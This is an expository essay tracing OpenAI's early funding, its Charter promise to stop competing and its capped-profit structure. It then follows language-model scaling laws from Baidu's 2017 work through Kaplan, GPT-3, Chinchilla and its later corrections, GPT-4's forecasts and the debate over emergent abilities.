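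The emails contain some signs that OpenAI sped up its rival, DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever reported with evident pride that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to produce new results. Six months later Karpathy told Musk that a laboratory that couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing might be making things worse by helping Google "for free". These episodes don't show how fast DeepMind would have moved alone, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a new laboratory only does what another would have done in its place.

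A funder could accept Ben Hoffman's objection and still want influence over OpenAI once it existed. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and in return its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and saw the partnership as a chance to discuss such questions. It also disclosed that Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

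### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's leaders knew that a race could be dangerous. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. That April OpenAI publicly promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

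The clause makes the participation argument conditional. A developer that builds AI only because someone worse would otherwise build it loses that reason when someone equally careful is about to succeed. This is like George the chemist learning that the person who would take the job in his place is also scrupulous, and OpenAI promised to step aside in that situation. The promise also implies that the last stretch of development isn't fixed, since OpenAI's withdrawal would allow more time for safety precautions.

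But the promise covers only some races. OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned, and its founders had described the leading one as a possible dictatorship. If the leader was reckless, OpenAI could keep competing, although haste would be especially dangerous then. To apply the clause, OpenAI would also have to know how close a rival was, which the rival might want to hide. Two laboratories might each have a better-than-even chance of success, and the clause doesn't settle which of them should yield. In the same document, OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities until the clause took effect, because it believed policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A developer following both commitments would race until a rival was close to succeeding, and then might stop.

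### Compute and the capped profit

Staying at the cutting edge was becoming expensive. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's Law for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

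This trend related compute to time rather than to loss, so it was not a scaling law. It was relevant to the third step of the participation argument, that someone will pay, because it showed that developers had been willing to increase their compute more than tenfold each year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) argued that experiments would soon become unaffordable at this rate. If prices stayed the same, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to $15 billion in three years.

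The growth did slow. In a larger set of systems, the doubling time was 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021, or about a fourfold increase each year. For the period OpenAI studied, the same set gives 3.7 months, close to the original figure, so OpenAI's measurement was fairly accurate. But without a few exceptionally large projects near the end of that period, the doubling time is 4.5 months. A spending trend can slow whenever people run short of money, so it is a poor basis for calling anything inevitable.

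The trend meant that OpenAI needed much more money. The founders had announced $1 billion in funding in 2015 because Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's budget. But according to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding compute. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

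In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and board members with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said it was expanding faster than planned because compute investments were growing exponentially. It also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors then received nothing.

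The change follows from the 2015 argument. If OpenAI existed to beat Google to AGI, and that required compute on Google's scale, then it had no purpose unless it could raise the money. But investors expect a return, and each funding round gave OpenAI another reason to keep competing. The cap on returns and the merger promise could only partly offset this.

### What became of the promises

In a 2023 statement on its plans for AGI, OpenAI still listed both safeguards, the Charter clause and the cap, among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

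OpenAI restructured in 2025, and its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Around the same time, OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Musk's lawsuit sought to undo the restructuring, but in May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026).

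The stop-and-assist clause has lost prominence, though OpenAI has not formally repealed it. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause unchanged in June 2026. But by then Altman (2026) had published five new principles, in *Our principles*, that mention neither the clause nor a cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI (2026) says these five guide its work. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside. Altman's worry about concentrated power has persisted. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring.

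In place of the clause, Altman writes that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He sets no trigger and doesn't promise to give way to anyone. But unlike the 2018 clause, the new wording allows for several developers and governments to hold back together, including developers that OpenAI would not trust to finish first.

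## The first scaling laws for language models, 2017 to 2020

When OpenAI's founders decided to bet on computing power, they had no measurements of how language models improve with scale. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published some in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They wanted to know how far a program's errors would fall if it had more examples to learn from. They asked because a company can decide to buy more data and computation, whereas inventing a better design for a neural network depends on what they called "unreliable epiphany".

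They shuffled a large training set and cut it into portions, starting at about 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubling each time. For each portion they searched for the model size that worked best, and they scored every model on the same unseen examples. The experiments covered four fields and used about 50 years' worth of time on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Once there was enough data to do better than guessing, errors followed a power law in every field, but the slopes differed greatly:

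| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 0.31 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.13 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. If the exponent is a, halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Earlier theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, four times as much data would halve the error.

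Better designs lowered the whole curve of loss against data without making it steeper. Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent for predicting words, so doubling the data cut their losses by nearly the same percentage. In these tests, a laboratory with a slightly worse design could therefore catch up by using more data.

OpenAI was not the only group that could have discovered these regularities, as other researchers were finding similar patterns. Amodei was the first author of a 2016 paper in which speech-recognition errors fell as a power law of the amount of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) went further than the Baidu work by predicting error from data and model size together. A later thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), describes OpenAI's language results as very similar to the 2019 paper's but at a much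 larger scale.

### What OpenAI measured

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published the study that made scaling laws famous. They mainly used Transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers had invented in 2017. Their text came from web pages linked in well-rated posts on the forum Reddit. It contained about 23 billion tokens, some of which they set aside for testing. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, which the researchers excluded because the trend was cleaner without them.

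A model's loss depends on its size, training data and compute. To measure the effect of one factor, Kaplan and colleagues had to make sure the other two weren't limiting the model's performance.

For model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full text until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text. They stopped each of these runs when the loss on unseen text stopped improving, because after that a model mostly memorises its training text. For compute, they compared models of different sizes at each budget and kept the lowest loss any of them reached. They also corrected for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, because large batches waste some compute early in training.

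Each factor gave a formula of the same kind:

L = (k / X)ᵃ

Here X is the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the amount of compute. The fitted value of k depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning, while the exponent a determines how much an increase helps:

| Factor | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
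| Parameters | 0.076 | Loss falls 16% | 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | Loss falls 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | Loss falls 11% | 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase must be split between a larger model and more training. The trends held across eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data, so the data law was tested over the narrowest range.

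The network's design made surprisingly little difference. With the number of parameters fixed, a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. The LSTM, an older type of network, predicted words near the start of a passage as well as a Transformer did but fell behind on later ones. The models had slightly higher losses on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, but these losses fell in the same way as the models grew.

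Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain any of this. They called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious" and warned that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust them. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which inventions drive it.

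### What the compute law predicts

The figure of a million is the multiple of compute, m, that would halve the loss. It satisfies m^0.05 = 2, so m is 2^20, or 1,048,576. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Before correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues had an exponent of 0.057, which would put the multiple at about 190,000. The exponent of 0.048 that OpenAI used for its next set of models would put it at 1.9 million. All these figures assume that the fit continues to hold and that nothing else improves, including the training methods.

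The formula predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, but not when or whether anyone will pay for that compute. Predicting a date requires an assumption about spending. Multiplying compute by a million takes about 20 doublings. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, as OpenAI estimated in 2018, that would take less than six years. At the slower rate in the later data, a doubling every 6.2 months, it would take about ten years, and at the pace of Moore's Law, about forty.

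A reliable forecast may reassure investors, but it covers only loss. Paying ten times as much for an 11% lower loss is attractive only to someone who expects the lower loss to bring valuable abilities.

### Bigger models before more text

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73 and the amount of text as compute to the power of 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about five times as large and train it on only about twice as much text.

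"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that large models learn more from each token, so they can reach a given loss after seeing less text than small models need. Training a small model until it stops improving is therefore wasteful. The paper recommended stopping when the loss was still about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. Compared with the usual practice of training to within about 2% of that level, this would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

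Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that this advice got the balance between model size and data wrong. Hestness and colleagues had already found that data should grow faster than model size, which was a reason to doubt the advice. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement but did not resolve it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its own laws could not all hold forever. If a developer followed its advice, the amount of training text would grow so slowly that, under the data law, the loss could fall only as compute to the power of −0.03. Under the compute law, the loss falls faster, with an exponent of −0.05, so that law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way.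 It suggested that a model at that point might have learned everything it reliably could from text.

### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI tested the trend on a much larger model, GPT-3, announced in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest was ten times the size of any previous language model of its type and more than a hundred times the size of the largest in the earlier study. Following the advice about compute, they used far less text relative to model size than was usual.

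The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight departure. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, and the trend line in the GPT-3 paper gives 1.73. Because the formula was published before GPT-3, this agreement is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

Brown and colleagues also gave the models "few-shot" tests. In these, the model read solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, and then a new case to solve. The model's parameters stayed the same, so anything it learned came from reading the examples. An earlier model had scored 4% this way on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. GPT-3 scored 29.9%, though a smaller model trained specifically for such questions had reached 36.6%. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, the best result for any model that had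 to answer without looking things up.

Results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, show that a smooth improvement in loss can hide a qualitative change in what models can do. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and showed the models some examples. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by about 10 percentage points to 86.4%, against a previous record of 68%. The format apparently confused the small model, although the large one could learn from it.

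GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including several that required it to compare two sentences or understand a long passage. A programming error had left some test questions in its training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues found that the leaked questions had little effect on most scores, and they marked or withheld the doubtful ones. Their results support a link between lower loss and greater ability up to the size of GPT-3, but the team had no formula to predict which ability would improve next. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that forecasts of scores on such tasks need their own curves because the laws for loss do not supply them.

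### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the laws beyond text. They trained Transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, an image with a caption, or the answer to a mathematical problem. The same kind of curve appeared each time, with one addition:

L = L∞ + (k / X)ᵃ

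L∞ is the irreducible loss, the minimum that even a perfect predictor would have. The remaining term is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

For images, video and mathematics, the exponents for compute lay between about 0.10 and 0.19. Halving the reducible loss would take about 40 to 1,000 times the compute, compared with a million times to halve the loss for language. But Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss of language, because even GPT-3's curve had not begun to flatten. The language exponent of 0.05 therefore describes the total loss. If some of that loss is irreducible, the reducible part is falling faster than the exponent suggests.

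Henighan and colleagues found that models of about a billion parameters could predict tiny images, eight pixels on each side, almost perfectly. Using somewhat larger images, they then retrained the models to recognise objects. Accuracy kept improving with model size even after the loss at predicting images had nearly levelled off. The last small reductions in loss can evidently contain useful information, so a flattening loss curve doesn't prove that a model has stopped getting better.

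The results on mathematics were less encouraging. Henighan and colleagues tested the models on harder problems than any in training. Larger models did better, but only by as much as their better scores on ordinary problems would predict, so size did not further improve their ability to generalize beyond the training examples. The models were small and the problems were computer-generated, but the result was a reason not to assume that a falling loss would lead to every kind of reasoning.

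### The scaling hypothesis

Many readers connected these measurements with a broader argument about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, published ten months before the OpenAI study, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

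Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in their own knowledge get quick results but then plateau, while general methods keep improving. This resembles the argument from history that Sutskever had made inside OpenAI in 2017, and it has the same weakness. Sutton chose successful cases after the fact and fitted no curve, so his lesson can't be used to work out how much computation a problem needs. He was also writing about search and learning in general, and did not claim that predicting text would lead to human-level AI.

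The independent writer Gwern Branwen did draw roughly that conclusion after GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in 2020 and has since revised, he describes a strong and a weaker form of the hypothesis. Under the strong form, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different tasks. Under the weaker form, which he attributes to DeepMind, scale is necessary but researchers must still invent the right parts of a mind one by one.

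Branwen's argument starts from what a model must learn in order to predict text. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. After that, each improvement is smaller and harder to get. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses, though any human reader would notice the difference. People achieve a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between models and people must consist of things like logic, cause and effect, and understanding other people's plans, so a model that closed it would have to understand what it reads.

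Branwen admits that this argument alone never convinced him, because a model might need more text than exists, or might use all its capacity to memorise facts and never learn to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 had learned new tasks from examples while its loss stayed on the curve. That was a reasonable response to the evidence, but the curve itself only supports the claim that loss will keep falling. The claim that particular abilities will follow comes from the argument about text and from a few models' test scores. Branwen concedes that nobody had made numerical predictions of what GPT-3 would be able to do, and that nobody knew what a larger model would learn.

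He also overstates how far the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He writes that it halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. By the compute law, halving it would have required about a million times GPT-2's compute, far more than was used to train GPT-3. The correction helps his case, because it means that the new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss than he thought.

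A sceptical reply, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that models would get better at prediction and that people would make wonderful things with them. But it forecast that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast was wrong, since language models have gone on to produce important new mathematics. This doesn't establish the strong scaling hypothesis, because developers also added other kinds of training.

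### A recipe for rivals

Branwen was puzzled that Google and DeepMind had not built something like GPT-3 first. They had the hardware, the money and the people. He concluded that they did not believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did. GPT-3 persuaded few people at first. According to his later *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many researchers dismissed the GPT-3 paper as a disappointing result from a wastefully large model.

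In *Are we in an AI overhang*, a post from July 2020, Andy Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later he wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears", and that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought. His mistake shows why a scaling law can't establish the third step of the argument from inevitability, that someone will pay. The curve was public and the companies had the money, but executives still had to decide that a lower loss was worth the expense.

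Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies, found that DeepMind had built Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020. Outsiders did not know this, and in late October Branwen was still pointing out that no other model had come near GPT-3. Meta did not successfully reproduce GPT-3 until May 2022. For most developers, the main obstacles were compute and skilled staff. DeepMind and Google already had both, but seemed to have been slowed by not realising how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

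OpenAI's papers gave them that knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues had explained how to divide a budget, and Brown and colleagues listed the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for all eight of their models. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener wrote that once scientists know a problem has an answer, they are already about halfway to finding it. The scaling papers also gave rivals an estimate of the return on each further investment. One reader worried in the comments on Jones's post that even discussing why Google had fallen behind amounted to persuading other groups to compete with OpenAI.

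Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had kept the papers private, another developer would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, but the earlier work at Baidu and elsewhere makes a short delay plausible. The estimate supports the single-actor reading of inevitability, at least for this discovery, because it implies that withholding the papers would not have kept the method hidden for long.

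The same estimate suggests that OpenAI influenced the pace of its rivals. Rethink Priorities judged publicity about GPT-3 to be the most important factor that sped up similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. OpenAI had some control over this publicity. It seems to have held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and Rethink Priorities thinks the delay probably slowed other developers significantly. Several of the researchers who wrote these papers later worked at Anthropic, where they cited the speed of competitors as a reason to build such models themselves.

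## Corrections to the laws and the step from loss to ability, 2022 to 2024

From 2020 to early 2022, developers largely followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice and used extra compute to train larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3 had. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this was a good use of compute by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that the large models of the day were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

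### Size and data should grow together

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and training text. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too little capacity and larger ones used up the budget before training on enough text. Third, they fitted a single formula to the results of both experiments.

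The methods gave similar answers. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 study. At 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of the increase into size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this directly by training two models with the same compute, 10²¹ operations. One had 4.7 billion parameters, close to what the older law recommended, and the other had 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

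Their formula is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss that comes from having limited text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For DeepMind's two large models they give:

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, including E |
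|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Limited text adds nearly five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size does. The formula also gives the best split of a fixed budget between size and text. A model that is 1% larger must train on 1% less text, which lowers the size term by about 0.34% and raises the data term by about 0.28%. The split is best when these two changes cancel, so that 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. For Gopher the two products are 0.018 and 0.070, so DeepMind should have built a smaller model and trained it on more text.

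DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test this conclusion, and the model beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only four tasks. A group of forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Because it was smaller than Gopher, it also took less compute to run.

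The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla used a slightly better training procedure as well as more text. The extra text also raised the chance that test material had leaked into training, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where leakage worried them less, than to the improvement in loss. They had only two comparable models at this scale. They also saw a slight bend in the trend, which suggested that the best model size for very large compute budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated.

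Developers remember the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens but needed about 4 trillion under this rule. Text had become scarce in a way that the 2020 laws had not suggested. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule calls for, because a small model is cheaper to use.

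### Why the 2020 study gave different advice

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong mainly in how they set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for long and short runs. Two later studies found that using the same schedule mattered little.

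Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team had left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which are a small part of a large model but most of a tiny one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million parameters in the 2020 count has about 5.7 million in full, and one with 10 million has about 20 million, so a tenfold increase in the 2020 count is only a 3.5-fold increase in the full count. Many models in the 2020 study were small enough for this to make the best model size appear to grow much faster than it did.

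Pearce and Song tested the explanation by using the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models of the sizes used in 2020, then counting parameters the 2020 way. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out those for the vocabulary.

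Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiment and corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs and two collections of text:

| Step | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
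| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. In their 2020 work, the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero at the start of training, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than the best total training length for some of the small models. It made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the need for text appeared to barely grow with scale. Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. In the last step, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up and still matched the Chinchilla result.

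### Mistakes in the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla study had errors of its own. With the published constants, the test for the best split gives Chinchilla products of 0.028 for size and 0.046 for text, so by the study's own formula the model was still too large. At this scale the formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla was trained at about that ratio.

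In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, checked Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the results from a graph in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these results poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

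They found two causes. The paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants. The researchers had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, and the average was small enough to meet the program's stopping condition too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the second mistake.

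The new fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the expected advantage is less than half what the published constants implied. Chinchilla's two products now almost match, at 0.028 for both size and text, which agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate of the irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, so extending the curve beyond Chinchilla can lower the loss by at most 0.16 instead of 0.25. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently checked the same graph and put the exponent for model size at about 0.50, with a range more than forty times as wide as the original.

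Within four years researchers had replaced the advice about model size and then corrected most of the constants behind the new advice. None of this changed the finding that loss falls smoothly. Pearce and Song showed that even the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents for compute were compatible. Kaplan and colleagues reported about 0.05 for the total loss, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.16 to 0.18 for the reducible part. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's kind of curve to artificial Chinchilla results, they got about 0.07. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they fit the total loss.

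The larger exponents make scaling look more rewarding. Halving the total loss would take about a million times as much compute under the 2020 law, but halving the reducible part takes only about 50 to 90 times as much under the corrected laws. The corrections therefore strengthened step 1 of the argument from inevitability, that loss falls predictably with compute. Teams using different text and methods had looked hard for faults and found only errors in the details.

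### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI put the laws to a harder test with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve with an irreducible term to the losses of smaller models, each trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI used the curve to forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The final loss was almost exactly as forecast. In *GPT-4*, the page that announced the model, OpenAI called it its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance.

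OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders could see the match on a graph but could not repeat the calculation. Even so, a correct forecast across a factor of 10,000 in compute is strong evidence for step 1.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's ability to solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, where a model passes a problem if its code works. The company sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, it recorded forecasts based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

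To make these forecasts, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which improved with compute as predictably as loss does. This works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. The method can therefore forecast how fast a model will improve at something it can already do a little, but it can't predict the appearance of a new ability.

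The company also admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. GPT-4's accuracy rose sharply on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on the task, so a forecast based on that trend would have been for a further decline. GPT-4 also scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%, although the two models' losses on OpenAI's code in Pachocki's 2026 post differ by only about 0.08. The report contains no advance forecast of the exam result.

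### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers were already arguing about jumps like these. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As compute grows, the score stays near chance and then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, models did no better than chance up to about 10²² operations and were well above it at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

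Wei and colleagues' most striking case was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues had suggested that its design might be the cause. But PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, did better than chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. Scale did help, though GPT-3's results had given good reason to doubt it would. Wei and colleagues concluded that tasks no current model can do are good candidates for the next unexpected ability. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data might produce it in a smaller model.

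Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵:

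| Chance of each digit being right | Chance of the whole answer being right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

As a model grows, its chance of getting each digit right can rise steadily while its score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks.

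Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities they examined on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer and the multiple-choice rule. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

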